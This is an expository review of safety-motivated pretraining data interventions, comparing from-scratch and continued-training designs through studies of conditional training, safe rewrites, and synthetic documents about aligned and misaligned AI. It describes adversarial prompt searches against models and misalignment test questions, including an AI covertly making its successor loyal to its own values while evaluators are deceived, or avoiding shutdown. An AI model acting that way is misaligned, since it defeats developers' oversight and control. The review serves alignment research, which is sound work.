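# Pretraining data interventions tested both from scratch and by continued training

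## The two designs and how their results are compared

A pretraining data intervention is a deliberate change to the text a language model learns from, made by adding, removing, rewriting or labelling documents. Safety researchers care about such changes because a model's knowledge and many of its habits come from that text. For example, they want to know whether a model trained without documents about dangerous pathogens stays ignorant of them, or whether training on documents about well-behaved AI systems makes a model behave better. They can train a new model from scratch on the changed text, which is slow and expensive, or continue training an existing model on it for a short time, which is cheap. Few studies have tested the same change both ways, so it is still partly unclear how far researchers can trust the results of continued training.

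### From random weights to an assistant

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training starts from random weights. An algorithm called an optimizer compares the model's predictions with the text that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, or loss. Pretraining means doing this over a huge body of text.

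The Allen Institute for AI has documented its Olmo 3 models in enough detail for them to serve as an example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, then training on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but needs post-training to become an assistant. Post-training uses example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the 32B-parameter model, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, on up to 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU hour, the total cost was $2.75 million.

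"Midtraining" is the least settled of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, while *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of "annealing-style phases" with better data and adapted learning rates. Both describe a late part of base-model training with its own data and learning-rate schedule.

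During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Training can resume from any checkpoint, on the original text or on something else. Ettinger and colleagues released all of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can experiment on a partly trained model without paying for the earlier training.

The learning rate sets how far each batch of text moves the weights. It usually climbs during a brief warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve, which Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, write in a form equivalent to

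η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp)

where p runs from 0 at the end of the warm-up to 1 at the end of the run. The rate η therefore starts at η_max and ends at η_min, commonly a tenth of the maximum. A finished model sits at that low final rate and takes in new text slowly, so researchers who want to teach it something usually raise the rate again and let it fall a second time. In the 6.9B-parameter runs of Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, the rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.000012 during pretraining, went back up to 0.000225 for midtraining, fell to zero, and rose to 0.000225 once more for a final billion tokens.

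Ibrahim and colleagues found that models adapted to new data much better this way than at a constant low rate. By contrast, *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), which extended a model's training from 8 trillion to 8.3 trillion tokens, found that any warm-up lowered accuracy and recommended that the rate keep falling from where pretraining left it. Two continued-training studies can therefore differ in how much their new text changed the weights, regardless of what the text contained.

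### A new model or a continued one

In the from-scratch arm of a comparison, a model starts from random weights, and the intervention applies throughout training. In the continued arm, a model starts from an existing checkpoint, and the intervention applies only during the further training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) call the first design a pretraining experiment and the second a continual pretraining experiment. They write that cost severely limits pretraining experiments, because what a single project expects to learn may often not justify training a general-purpose model.

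The runs of Tice and colleagues show roughly how much more it costs to train from scratch than to continue pretraining. Each model saw about 550 billion tokens before post-training, and a complete run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. Training on a further billion tokens adds less than 0.2% to the token count and costs about $60 at the same rate. Post-training narrows the gap, since the continued model also needs it if the experiment is meant to study an assistant's behaviour. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) name post-training as the main obstacle to the faithful version of such experiments, because every change to the corpus requires another full round of it before anyone can measure the effect.

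Besides saving money, continued pretraining can come close to the results of training from scratch. Ibrahim and colleagues took a 10B-parameter model trained on one 300-billion-token corpus and continued training it on another, raising the learning rate again and using 5% replay (earlier data mixed back in to limit forgetting). Its average loss on the two corpora ended at 1.89, against 1.87 for a model trained from scratch on both. Sharing a checkpoint can also make the comparison cleaner. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) branched dozens of altered runs off a single clean run. This cut their training budget by 53.6% and reduced the random variation between treated and untreated models, because the models shared much of their training history.

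However, an intervention that affects 1% of the tokens could change how a model answers questions about shutdown while barely changing its average loss. A group that has run only the continued arm also may not know whether its result overestimates or underestimates the effect of training from scratch. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B further on synthetic documents about compassion, allows for both possibilities. The effect may be inflated because the model was trained on those documents last, or it may be a lower bound on what mixing them in from the start would achieve.

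### The share reproduced

To compare the arms, one first needs an effect in each. Bordt and Pawelczyk write it as the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it, and the same definition works for both designs as long as each arm has its own control. The share reproduced is then a ratio:

share reproduced = (treated − control, continued arm) ÷ (treated − control, from-scratch arm)

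In an invented example, a model trained from scratch on ordinary text picks the harmful option on a test 40% of the time, and one trained from scratch with the intervention picks it 20% of the time, so the from-scratch effect is −20 points. A released checkpoint trained a little longer on ordinary text scores 38%. Several results are then possible for the continued arm.

| Continued, with intervention | Effect in continued arm | Share reproduced | Meaning |
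|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | −10 points | 0.5 | The cheap design shows half the effect |
| 18% | −20 points | 1 | The two designs agree |
| 12% | −26 points | 1.3 | The cheap design overstates the effect by 30% |
| 44% | +6 points | −0.3 | The cheap design gets the direction wrong |

The ratio is unreliable when the from-scratch effect is close to zero. If that effect were −0.5 points and the continued effect −5, the ratio would be 10. If retraining the from-scratch pair with a different random seed moved its effect by one point, to +0.5, the ratio would become −10, even though the continued effect hadn't changed. In such cases, papers need to report both effects as plain differences, along with an estimate of the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) does this for single passages planted in pretraining. For one type of passage, the effect at step 249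 was 1.6 times the smallest effect the comparison could have detected at the end of training, so the comparison would have detected the effect if it had stayed that size.

Even with a large denominator, the ratio is less precise than its decimals suggest, because most groups can afford only one run per arm. Kocyigit and colleagues, for example, used a single data ordering and a single initialization for each model size. With one run, the difference between a share of 0.8 and a share of 1.1 may be noise. The ratio can also be limited because percentages can't fall below zero. If the from-scratch intervention had lowered the invented 40% to 2%, a drop of 38 points, a continued model starting from 38% could not have shown a share above 1.

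### What has to match

A share of 0.5 is hard to interpret if the continued arm used half as much text. For the share to reflect only the design, both arms should have the same intervention text, dose, total number of training tokens, learning-rate schedule, model and evaluation. The continued arm also needs a control that has been through further training. Some of these conditions are easy to meet, but others conflict with each other.

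The training text is the easiest thing to match between the two designs, but matching it still takes care. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections into pretraining documents. They compared models trained on the reflections from the first token with models trained on them only in midtraining. The midtraining group processed the annotated documents a second time but learned only from the reflections in them, so both groups trained on the same set of tokens.

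Dose is harder to compare between the two designs because the term can mean the number of intervention tokens a model sees or the number of times an inserted item repeats. It is also sometimes used loosely for concentration, the intervention's share of all training tokens. For example, five billion intervention tokens make up 1% of a 500-billion-token run from scratch, but they can't fit into a one-billion-token continuation. If a researcher keeps the concentration at 1% instead, the model sees only 10 million intervention tokens, one five-hundredth of the original number.

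A model given extra tokens has trained for longer as well as on different data, so the total amount of training has to be considered separately. Researchers often measure it in Chinchilla multiples, each equal to about 20 training tokens per parameter. A 6.9B-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens is at about four multiples. When Ibrahim and colleagues add replayed text to a run, they remove an equal amount of new text so that the models they compare use the same amount of computation.

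Learning rates differ between continued-training studies, and they can also make comparisons of data within one design unreliable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that in small-scale tests, even slight changes to the learning rate led to inconsistent conclusions about which data were better. Less visible settings may matter as well. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared its own treated run with a published control run that had the same optimizer settings, but could not rule out that execution details, such as how the run resumed after interruptions, caused part of the shift on documents it had never injected.

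A comparison of the two designs on "the same model" should match more than the parameter count. *Alignment midtraining for animals* used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, whereas a from-scratch run changes every weight. The starting checkpoint matters too, and many studies of synthetic documents start from a post-trained model. In tests by Nutter and colleagues, an unmodified Qwen3-14B assigned a 3% probability to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real. Training the post-trained model on unrelated synthetic documents raised the figure to 53%. Training the base model instead, then adding the resulting weight change to the post-trained model, raised it to 18%.

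Both designs should be evaluated with the same questions and prompts at the same stage, because the effect in a base model can be quite different from the effect after post-training.

The clean continuation control is a copy of the same checkpoint, trained further for the same number of tokens on the same schedule, without the intervention. It is needed because restarting training changes a model even when the data stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues continued training a model on its original corpus, and raising the learning rate to its old maximum increased the loss by as much as 0.1. Switching to a different corpus under the same schedule increased the loss on the old one by 0.35, so a good part of the apparent effect of new data came from the restart. In the invented example, the original checkpoint might have scored 40% before further training brought its clean copy to 38%. Measured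 against the original, the treated model at 28% shows an effect of −12 points and a share of 0.6, but the intervention accounts for only −10 points and a share of 0.5.

Some good examples of this control come from outside safety research. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) continued training one checkpoint of the 1.7B-parameter SmolLM2 for a billion tokens under five conditions, one of them plain continuation. The measured probability of copying stayed near 0.84 in the plain run but fell to 0.006 in a run with 3% synthetic documents, so further training alone cannot explain the drop. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) scores each continued run by its difference from a run that only replayed earlier data.

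### Why removal is a special case

This works best for interventions that add data. If a checkpoint has never been trained on a set of invented documents, continued training can introduce them for the first time, much as training from scratch would, only later. Researchers still have to check that the checkpoint's earlier training data didn't include the added material. Kocyigit and colleagues planned to insert test questions into training data, but found that around 10% of their test examples were already there. They dropped those examples from the tests before training the baseline.

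Removal does not carry over in the same way. A filter applied from the start keeps certain text out of a model's training entirely. If the same filter is applied only to the last billion of 551 billion tokens, the checkpoint has already trained on 550 billion unfiltered tokens, including text the filter would have removed. The continued arm then measures whether knowledge fades without further exposure to that text, while the from-scratch arm measures whether the knowledge forms at all. It would be unsurprising if the continued arm reproduced almost none of the from-scratch effect, and this would not be evidence that filtering fails. Researchers can try to erase the knowledge from a checkpoint by other means, but that is a different intervention, so a ratio between the two results would reflect the difference in methods more than the difference in designs.

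### Three grades of evidence

Published comparisons meet these conditions to very different degrees, and it helps to sort them by what they can support.

A full pair tests the same change on the same kind of model twice, once by training from scratch and once by continued training. The two arms have matching text, dose and evaluation, and each has a control. The share reproduced can be taken more or less at face value only when it comes from a full pair.

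A partial pair includes both designs, but the model, the dose or the data differ between them. For example, a group might train a small model from scratch on data with planted documents, then continue training a larger released checkpoint on data with similar documents. If both effects go in the same direction, we can be somewhat more confident about that direction. However, the ratio of the effect sizes reflects everything else that changed as well as the design.

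A timing-only comparison uses new runs that differ in when the intervention appears. The study by Minder and colleagues is one, because its midtraining is the cooldown at the end of a single planned run, and no finished model has its learning rate raised again. Runs that branch off midway and inherit the original schedule, like those of Kocyigit and colleagues, also count. Branching saves money, but the resulting model could have come from a single run planned from the first step. Such comparisons isolate the effect of when the text appears in training better than most full pairs could, but they leave out the learning-rate restart involved in continuing from a finished checkpoint.

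## Pretraining with human feedback: conditional training and filtering

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison of the two designs in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Developers at the time usually pretrained a language model on whatever text they had, including toxic passages, and corrected its behaviour afterwards. The researchers tested whether the correction works better during pretraining. They scored each sentence of the training text for an undesirable property and used the scores to train small models from scratch. They also used the scores to continue training models that had already completed half or nine-tenths of ordinary training. The from-scratch models did better on all three tasks, by a wide margin on two. However, the continued models received feedback on much less text, so this is only a partial comparison, and it is unclear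 whether the earlier start or the larger amount of feedback made the difference.

### The three tasks

The first task was to avoid toxic language. Korbak and colleagues scored text with Detoxify, a classifier trained on human-rated comments to estimate the probability that a comment is toxic.

The second was to avoid personal information. The scorer, Scrubadub, detects patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, as well as the names of people, places and organizations. Its score is the number of hits per character, so a news report scores higher for naming a mayor and a city, even though it reveals nothing private.

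The third was to write Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide, scored by the number of violations per character. Bad formatting is not much of a safety problem, but a program can check for it automatically. As with toxicity, a model given sloppy code tends to continue with more of it, even if the user wanted something better.

No person judged the training text directly, so "human feedback" in this work means the output of these three tools.

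All the models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124M parameters, which was tiny even in 2023. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about 1.3 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The training text was 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and papers, for the first two tasks, and 1.5 million Python files for the third.

Korbak and colleagues measured behaviour by having each model write 4,096 short passages without a prompt and averaging their scores. They call this average the misalignment score, and lower is better. The same tool scored these passages and the training text, so a model could also get a low score by learning to write bad text that the tool fails to detect. As a rough measure of general ability, they estimated how far each model's predictions were from those of a much larger model, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code.

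### Turning scores into training objectives

A training objective is a quantity that the optimizer tries to make as large as possible. Let a document x consist of segments x¹, …, xⁿ, which are sentences in prose and lines in code, and let π(x) be the probability the model assigns to the document. Standard training maximizes

L(x) = log π(x) = Σᵢ log π(xⁱ | x¹, …, xⁱ⁻¹)

An insult counts as much in this sum as any other text of the same length, so the model learns to produce insults about as often as they occur in the corpus.

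Both of the main alternatives use a reward R(xⁱ), which is the segment's score with the sign reversed, so that cleaner text has a higher reward. Filtering drops every document whose average reward falls below a threshold t:

L(x) = log π(x) if the average of R(xⁱ) is above t, and 0 otherwise

The researchers kept the best-scoring 25% of documents, according to their replies to readers of a blog post that summarizes the paper and shares its title, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Because the training budget stayed the same, the model trained on these documents about four times.

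Conditional training keeps all of the text and adds a label in front of each segment:

L(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ), where cⁱ is "good" if R(xⁱ) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise

The labels are two new tokens in the model's vocabulary. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The library closes at six on Fridays." If Detoxify gives it a toxicity score of 0.0002, which is under the limit of 0.00056 that Korbak and colleagues used, the sentence follows the "good" token in the training data. If Detoxify gives it 0.003, the same harmless sentence follows the "bad" token. Only about 5% of sentences counted as good under this limit, so on the toxicity task "bad" meant "not exceptionally safe". On the other two tasks the limit was zero, so a sentence was good if Scrubadub found nothing in it, and a line of code was good if it broke no rule.

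During training, the model learned which kinds of text follow each label. To generate text, the researchers prompted it with the "good" token and blocked it from producing the "bad" one. They also left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved general ability and barely worsened behaviour.

In a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets the method as an application of Bayes' rule:

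p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

The model starts from the distribution of internet text and shifts it towards text that the scorer would call good. A model without labels has to work out from the preceding words what kind of text it is in. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction as an average over the possible kinds f:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

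Whoever writes the context can therefore change p(f | context), for instance by starting with a few hostile sentences. Ideally, a label that supplies f directly removes the second factor. In practice, a hostile prompt still influences the model even when a "good" label precedes the prompt, as the adversarial tests below show.

Korbak and colleagues tried three other objectives that change how the model learns from a segment without changing the text. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of segments above the threshold and lowers the probability of the tokens in segments below it. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution to the objective by exp(R(xⁱ)/β), so a smaller β gives the reward more influence. Advantage-weighted regression uses the same formula but replaces the reward with the difference between the reward and the reward the model predicted at that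 point.

### Results from scratch

On toxicity, ordinary training ended with a misalignment score of 0.0141 and conditional training with 0.0011, which is 92% lower. The score was still falling for both conditional training and filtering when the training text ran out.

Filtering came first or second in behaviour on every task and beat conditional training on Python style. On personal information and Python style, though, it moved the model further from the larger reference model than any other method, which suggests that dropping three-quarters of the documents reduced its general ability somewhat. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity models averaged 72.1 with ordinary pretraining, 71.4 with conditional training and 71.0 with filtering. These differences are about the size of the variation between restarts. Conditional training did worse than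 ordinary training at solving programming problems. Filtering was the only method to close that gap, which it did on the more lenient of two measures.

Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity and poorly elsewhere. The two weighted objectives improved behaviour only slightly and reduced general ability.

Part of the effect of conditional training may come from prompting the model for clean text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reused the same sampling and toxicity scoring on models that had learned to associate documents with their web addresses. Starting a passage with English Wikipedia's address lowered toxicity in these models and, to a lesser extent, in a model with standard pretraining. Korbak and colleagues gave their ordinary models no such cue, so their figure of 0.0130 combines the effect of training on labels with the effect of requesting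 good text during generation.

### The continued arms

For the design that needs less compute, Korbak and colleagues took checkpoints from the ordinary training runs at 50% and 90% of the way through, after 1.66 billion and 2.97 billion tokens. They continued training the first on another 1.66 billion tokens and the second on another 300 million, once with each of the five feedback objectives. (Some of the figures give 330 million for the second amount, which fits the total slightly better.) All the models therefore trained on about the same total number of tokens, and the data came in the same order and batches as in the pretraining runs.

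They reset the learning-rate schedule at the start of each continuation and searched again for the best learning rate and batch size for every task and objective. For conditional training in the longer continuation, the toxicity settings stayed the same, with a learning rate of 0.0005. The learning rate dropped from 0.0005 to 0.0001 for personal information and from 0.0008 to 0.0001 for Python style, and the batch size doubled for both. This gives each design a fair chance, but the continued models on those two tasks took much smaller steps than the from-scratch models.

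The fullest set of printed scores is for personal information:

| Arm | Ordinary tokens | Tokens with feedback | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Continued from 50% | 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Continued from 90% | 2.97 billion | about 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

Korbak and colleagues attribute the score of 0.0023 to "finetuning on 3.3B tokens", and the thesis repeats the phrase. This must be a mistake, because 3.3 billion tokens was the entire training budget and no continued model received feedback on that much text. The setup has only two continued arms, so the score belongs to the short one. The paper also describes feedback from scratch as two to three times more effective than the short continuation, but by the printed scores, the short continuation produced about 1.8 times as much flagged information as the from-scratch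 model, and the long one about 1.4 times as much.

To calculate the share reproduced, one also needs the score of the ordinary model. Korbak and colleagues print it only for toxicity, where they show the continued scores as curves without stating their values. For personal information the opposite is true, and for Python style they plot everything. The share for personal information therefore depends on a baseline B:

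share reproduced = (B − continued score) ÷ (B − 0.0013)

| Assumed baseline B | Share, continued from 50% | Share, continued from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 0.005 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Even the short continuation captured most of the improvement if the baseline, the model's score after ordinary training, was high, but it captured less than half if the baseline was only a little above 0.0023. The ratios of 1.4 and 1.8 don't depend on the baseline and may be more useful for rare failures, because a continued model could reproduce 94% of the effect and still release 40% more personal information than the from-scratch model.

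Two details of the comparison affect these numbers in opposite directions. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training from scratch with the best of the five objectives in the continued arms, so the share for conditional training alone could be lower. Both designs also use the uninterrupted ordinary run as their control, with no clean continuation control, so any damage from the learning-rate reset would make the feedback look less effective.

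### Python style and adversarial prompts

The gap on Python style was much smaller. Neither continuation matched the from-scratch score, but Korbak and colleagues describe a significant gap only for toxicity and personal information. Researchers who tested only code formatting might well have concluded that continued training was good enough.

The researchers also tested the models with adversarial prompts. They used InstructGPT, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, to write prompts meant to elicit a particular failure. In each of ten rounds, they gave it examples from the growing pool of prompts, with more successful prompts more likely to be included, and it wrote 20 new ones. They repeated the procedure ten times for each model and averaged the results.

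Models trained with feedback throughout did better than those that received it only in the last tenth of training, and tended to do better than those that received it in the second half. The advantage was again clearest on toxicity and personal information. On personal information, the adversary needed ten rounds against the from-scratch model to reach the score that a continued-training model showed after one. But no model was safe from this kind of search, as scores for all of the feedback objectives were still rising after the tenth round, even for models trained from scratch.

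Continued training therefore correctly showed the direction of the effect in both kinds of test. Its shortfall under attack is harder to express as a single ratio, because the average depends on how long the adversary has been searching, and the ratio at round one would differ from the ratio at round ten.

### Filtering in both arms

As with any removal, filtering is at a disadvantage in the continued arms, because both checkpoints had already trained on unfiltered text.

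In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues plot each objective's score after pretraining and after continued training, including filtering's, but they don't print the values or discuss filtering separately. They report that the better an objective worked in general, the larger the advantage of starting from scratch tended to be. Filtering was one of the two strongest objectives from scratch, so if it followed this pattern, it lost more under continued training than the weighted objectives did. They single out conditional training as working well in both settings, but don't say the same of filtering.

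If the best objectives lose the most under continued training, they will look more alike there than they would from scratch, which matters to anyone using continued training to choose between methods. One reader of the post proposed developing the scorer and testing it through continued training, then pretraining a model from scratch once everything works. The results support this plan for finding out whether a scorer does anything useful. They give less support for using it to make a close choice between two good objectives, because a small difference under continued training could be a large one from scratch, or noise.

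### Early feedback or more feedback

Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers should bring in human preferences from the start of training. In their experiment, feedback on all of the text gave better results than feedback on only the last half or about the last tenth. The experiment can't show how much of this came from starting early, because the models that started later also trained on less text with feedback.

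The researchers offered both explanations. In the paper, they closely tied a model's alignment to the amount of feedback it receives during training. In the blog post, they proposed the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour, but said they had no strong evidence for it. They cited earlier findings that language models, especially larger ones, retain their training data, but noted that those models were not trained on an objective that actively pushes them to forget.

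These explanations predict different results for models trained on equal amounts of feedback. Halfway through its run, the from-scratch model has trained on 1.66 billion tokens, all with feedback. The first continued model trains on 1.66 billion ordinary tokens, then the same number with feedback. If only the amount of feedback matters, the halfway from-scratch model and the finished continued model should have similar scores. If bad behavior learned early is hard to undo, the from-scratch model should do better despite having half as much total training. A full test would also need a model trained on 3.32 billion tokens with labels on a random half of them.

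Increasing the feedback fivefold, from about 0.33 billion to 1.66 billion tokens, lowered the personal-information score from 0.0023 to 0.0018. If the score kept falling at the same proportional rate, doubling the feedback from there would lower it to about 0.0016. The from-scratch model reached 0.0013. By this rough estimate, the trend accounts for about two-fifths of the difference between the from-scratch model and the longer continuation, and something else accounts for the rest. But the trend comes from only two models, which also differ in when feedback started, so this is only weak evidence that the amount of feedback is not the whole explanation.

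Korbak and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to separating the effect of timing from that of dose. For the toxicity task, they trained one model with conditional training for the first half and ordinary training for the second, and another in the opposite order, so both received about the same dose. The researchers plot the results in the appendix but don't discuss them in the text. Even this test can't isolate the value of an early start, because the model that got feedback first then trained on 1.6 billion tokens without it and could have forgotten what it had learned.

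Apart from any old habits, the continued models also had to learn the two new tokens that conditional training uses. The researchers started each one near the average of all the other tokens, but behaviour and general ability still dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens of training. That is 6% of the longer continuation and almost a third of the shorter one, so learning the new tokens could partly explain why late conditional training did poorly. Filtering adds no new tokens, so a direct comparison of its losses with those of conditional training would have been informative.

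The study is also weaker evidence about standard practice than its conclusion suggests. By 2023 many developers were using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive. Korbak and colleagues tried a version of this on their checkpoints but left it out because its results were not competitive with their supervised methods. In the post they accept that pretraining with feedback is unlikely to be as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning for producing a usable assistant, but suggest that it could reduce how much reinforcement learning a model needs. Korbak's thesis extends this idea to a layered approach to alignment, in which pretraining with feedback gives later methods a better starting point. Testing that would require comparing assistants built from models pretrained with and without feedback, after identical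 post-training, which this study did not do.

Some evidence suggests that a small amount of feedback spread through training can work. Korbak and colleagues mention Google's PaLM 2, which had control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data and still got good results on toxicity. If this holds more widely, the timing or spacing of feedback matters more than its total amount. But PaLM 2 was a far larger model and had no matching continued-pretraining arm, so its results can't settle the question. A later study of safety-labelled pretraining varied the starting point more directly.

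### Larger models since 2023

The main question about a result from a 124M-parameter model is whether it holds for models people would use. When a reader of the post asked what would happen with billions of parameters, the researchers said they weren't sure but were somewhat encouraged by how well the method scaled with data.

Castillo and colleagues have since scaled conditional pretraining to 3 billion parameters. Their model, Mancelle-3B, replaces the two labels with 844 descriptions of what a stretch of text contains, which it receives through a separate channel that the text can't overwrite. It resisted adversarial prompts better than Pythia and Qwen models of similar size steered by other methods, and a 400M version beat a baseline of the same size trained with the same recipe. Castillo and colleagues conclude that developers can build in robust control if they start early. Their comparisons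 support the method, but they vary how researchers steer the models and don't vary when training for steering began. The results therefore leave open how well an existing 3B model could learn to use such a channel through continued training.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It used a 1.4B-parameter model, about eleven times the size of Korbak's. The researchers split each document into short stretches and had another model rewrite the unsafe ones as safe continuations, leaving the preceding text unchanged. The training data therefore still contained unsafe text, but the model learned to follow it with something safe. They continued training an existing Llama 2 model on the rewrites, and also trained the same architecture on them from random weights. The safety score is an average over five sets of tests, and a higher score means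 safer output.

| Arm | Original text | Rewritten text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, 2,000 steps | 75.5 | 86.5 | +11.0 |
| From scratch, 21,000 steps | 85.2 | 96.7 | +11.5 |

Tan and colleagues had thought that training from scratch might bring much larger improvements, but continued training reproduced 0.96 of the from-scratch gain in points. They also tried a variant in which a judge model chose between the rewrite and the model's own attempt, and trained on the winner. This raised the score by 9.5 points in the continued arm and 12.3 from scratch, a share of 0.77.

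Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they had a clean control for continued training, a model trained further on the original text. If they had instead measured from the Llama checkpoint, which scored 76.9 before any further training, the effect would have been 9.6 points and the share 0.83.

The two arms also differ in other ways. The from-scratch models trained for about ten times as many steps, at a learning rate a hundred times higher. They were also far weaker. When a judge compared their continuations of ordinary text with those of the original Llama model, the from-scratch baseline won 1.3% of the time and the version with rewrites 1.6%. Weak models can look safe because they write so little that makes sense. In one of the continued runs, the model collapsed into meaningless strings of words and scored 99.5 on safety. The from-scratch models' weakness may be why their baseline scored 85.2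 on safety when the continued one scored only 75.5.

That difference between the baselines makes the share of 0.96 hard to trust. If the score is read as the percentage of safe output, the rewrites cut unsafe output by 45% in the continued arm (from 24.5% to 13.5%) and by 78% from scratch (from 14.8% to 3.3%). Measured this way, continued training reproduced about 0.58 of the effect, which is much closer to the pattern Korbak and colleagues found.

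## Synthetic documents about AI behaviour added early, late or throughout

Whereas Korbak and colleagues changed how a model learns from existing text, Tice and colleagues added new text: millions of machine-written documents about AI systems that get a chance to misbehave. They trained 6.9B-parameter models with these documents included throughout training, only in midtraining, or only in a short continuation of a finished base model. Documents about well-behaved AIs made the models choose misbehaviour less often in every arm, and after post-training the effect in the continued model was 0.91 times the from-scratch effect. With documents about badly behaved AIs, the continued model chose misbehaviour more often than the baseline after post-training, while the from-scratch model chose it less often.

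This is the closest recent study to a full pair, but it is still only a partial one because the models trained from scratch were trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens as those given continued training.

### Imitating descriptions of AI

The web contains a lot of text about AI, including plots of films in which machines turn on people and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Given a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant", a language model predicts what an AI assistant would do next, and it may base that prediction on descriptions of AIs in its training data. If most of those descriptions are of misaligned systems, which act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, the model may behave in a misaligned way too. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It depends on out-of-context learning, in which a model learns a statement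 during training and later acts on it even though the statement isn't in the prompt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure the effect, basing them on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, based on a passage from the forecast *AI 2027*, the model has to design its own successor. It can either give the successor the goals in the developers' official specification, even if the model's own preferences disappear, or make the successor loyal to the model's values while evaluators believe that the official goals are in place.

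A model's misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which it selects the misaligned action, averaged over four wordings of the prompt with the options in both orders. A model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. As a check, Tice and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore easily tell which action is misaligned, which makes the scoring clear but also means that a model could get a low rate by recognizing the approved answer.

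The main set has 2,671 questions drawn from blogs, essays, podcasts and *AI 2027*, and the held-out set has 1,503 drawn from a textbook on AI safety. For each main question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film synopses. The prompt contained the question and both options, with instructions to explain why the AI chose as it did and not to copy the options word for word. For the question about the successor, one document is a textbook chapter about an AI that chooses genuine alignment, and another is a chapter about an AI that secretly preserves its own values. The collection has about 15 million documents and 11 billion tokens, and no document is based on the held-out questions.

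### How the arms differ

All the models had the same architecture and went through 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test's format. The baseline and both late arms started with a pretraining checkpoint from Deep Ignorance, an earlier project on filtering hazardous biology text.

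| Arm | Starts from | Synthetic tokens | Share of the text at that stage | Learning rate at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Random weights | 5 billion in pretraining, 0.5 billion in midtraining | About 1% | 0.0003 to 0.000012, then 0.000225 to 0 |
| Midtraining only | The baseline's checkpoint after pretraining | 0.5 billion | About 1% | 0.000225 to 0 |
| Continued | The baseline after midtraining | 0.5 billion, plus 0.5 billion of replay | 50% | 0.000225 to 0 |

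Tice and colleagues trained each arm once with aligned documents and once with misaligned ones. The two late arms used the same 500 million synthetic tokens, but in the continued arm these made up half of the text. The learning rate in that arm had just risen back to three-quarters of its pretraining peak. The continuation took roughly 240 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each.

The midtraining-only arm resembles the timing-only comparisons described earlier, but with a smaller dose. Only the continued arm shows what a researcher could do with a finished base model.

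### Results before post-training

On the main questions, the later the documents came, the more they changed the base models.

| Documents | Arm | Misalignment rate | Effect in points | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 44.7% | | |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | −35.5 | 1 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | −38.7 | 1.09 |
| Aligned | Continued | 0.9% | −43.8 | 1.23 |
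| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | +6.1 | 1 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | +22.5 | 3.69 |
| Misaligned | Continued | 73.5% | +28.8 | 4.72 |

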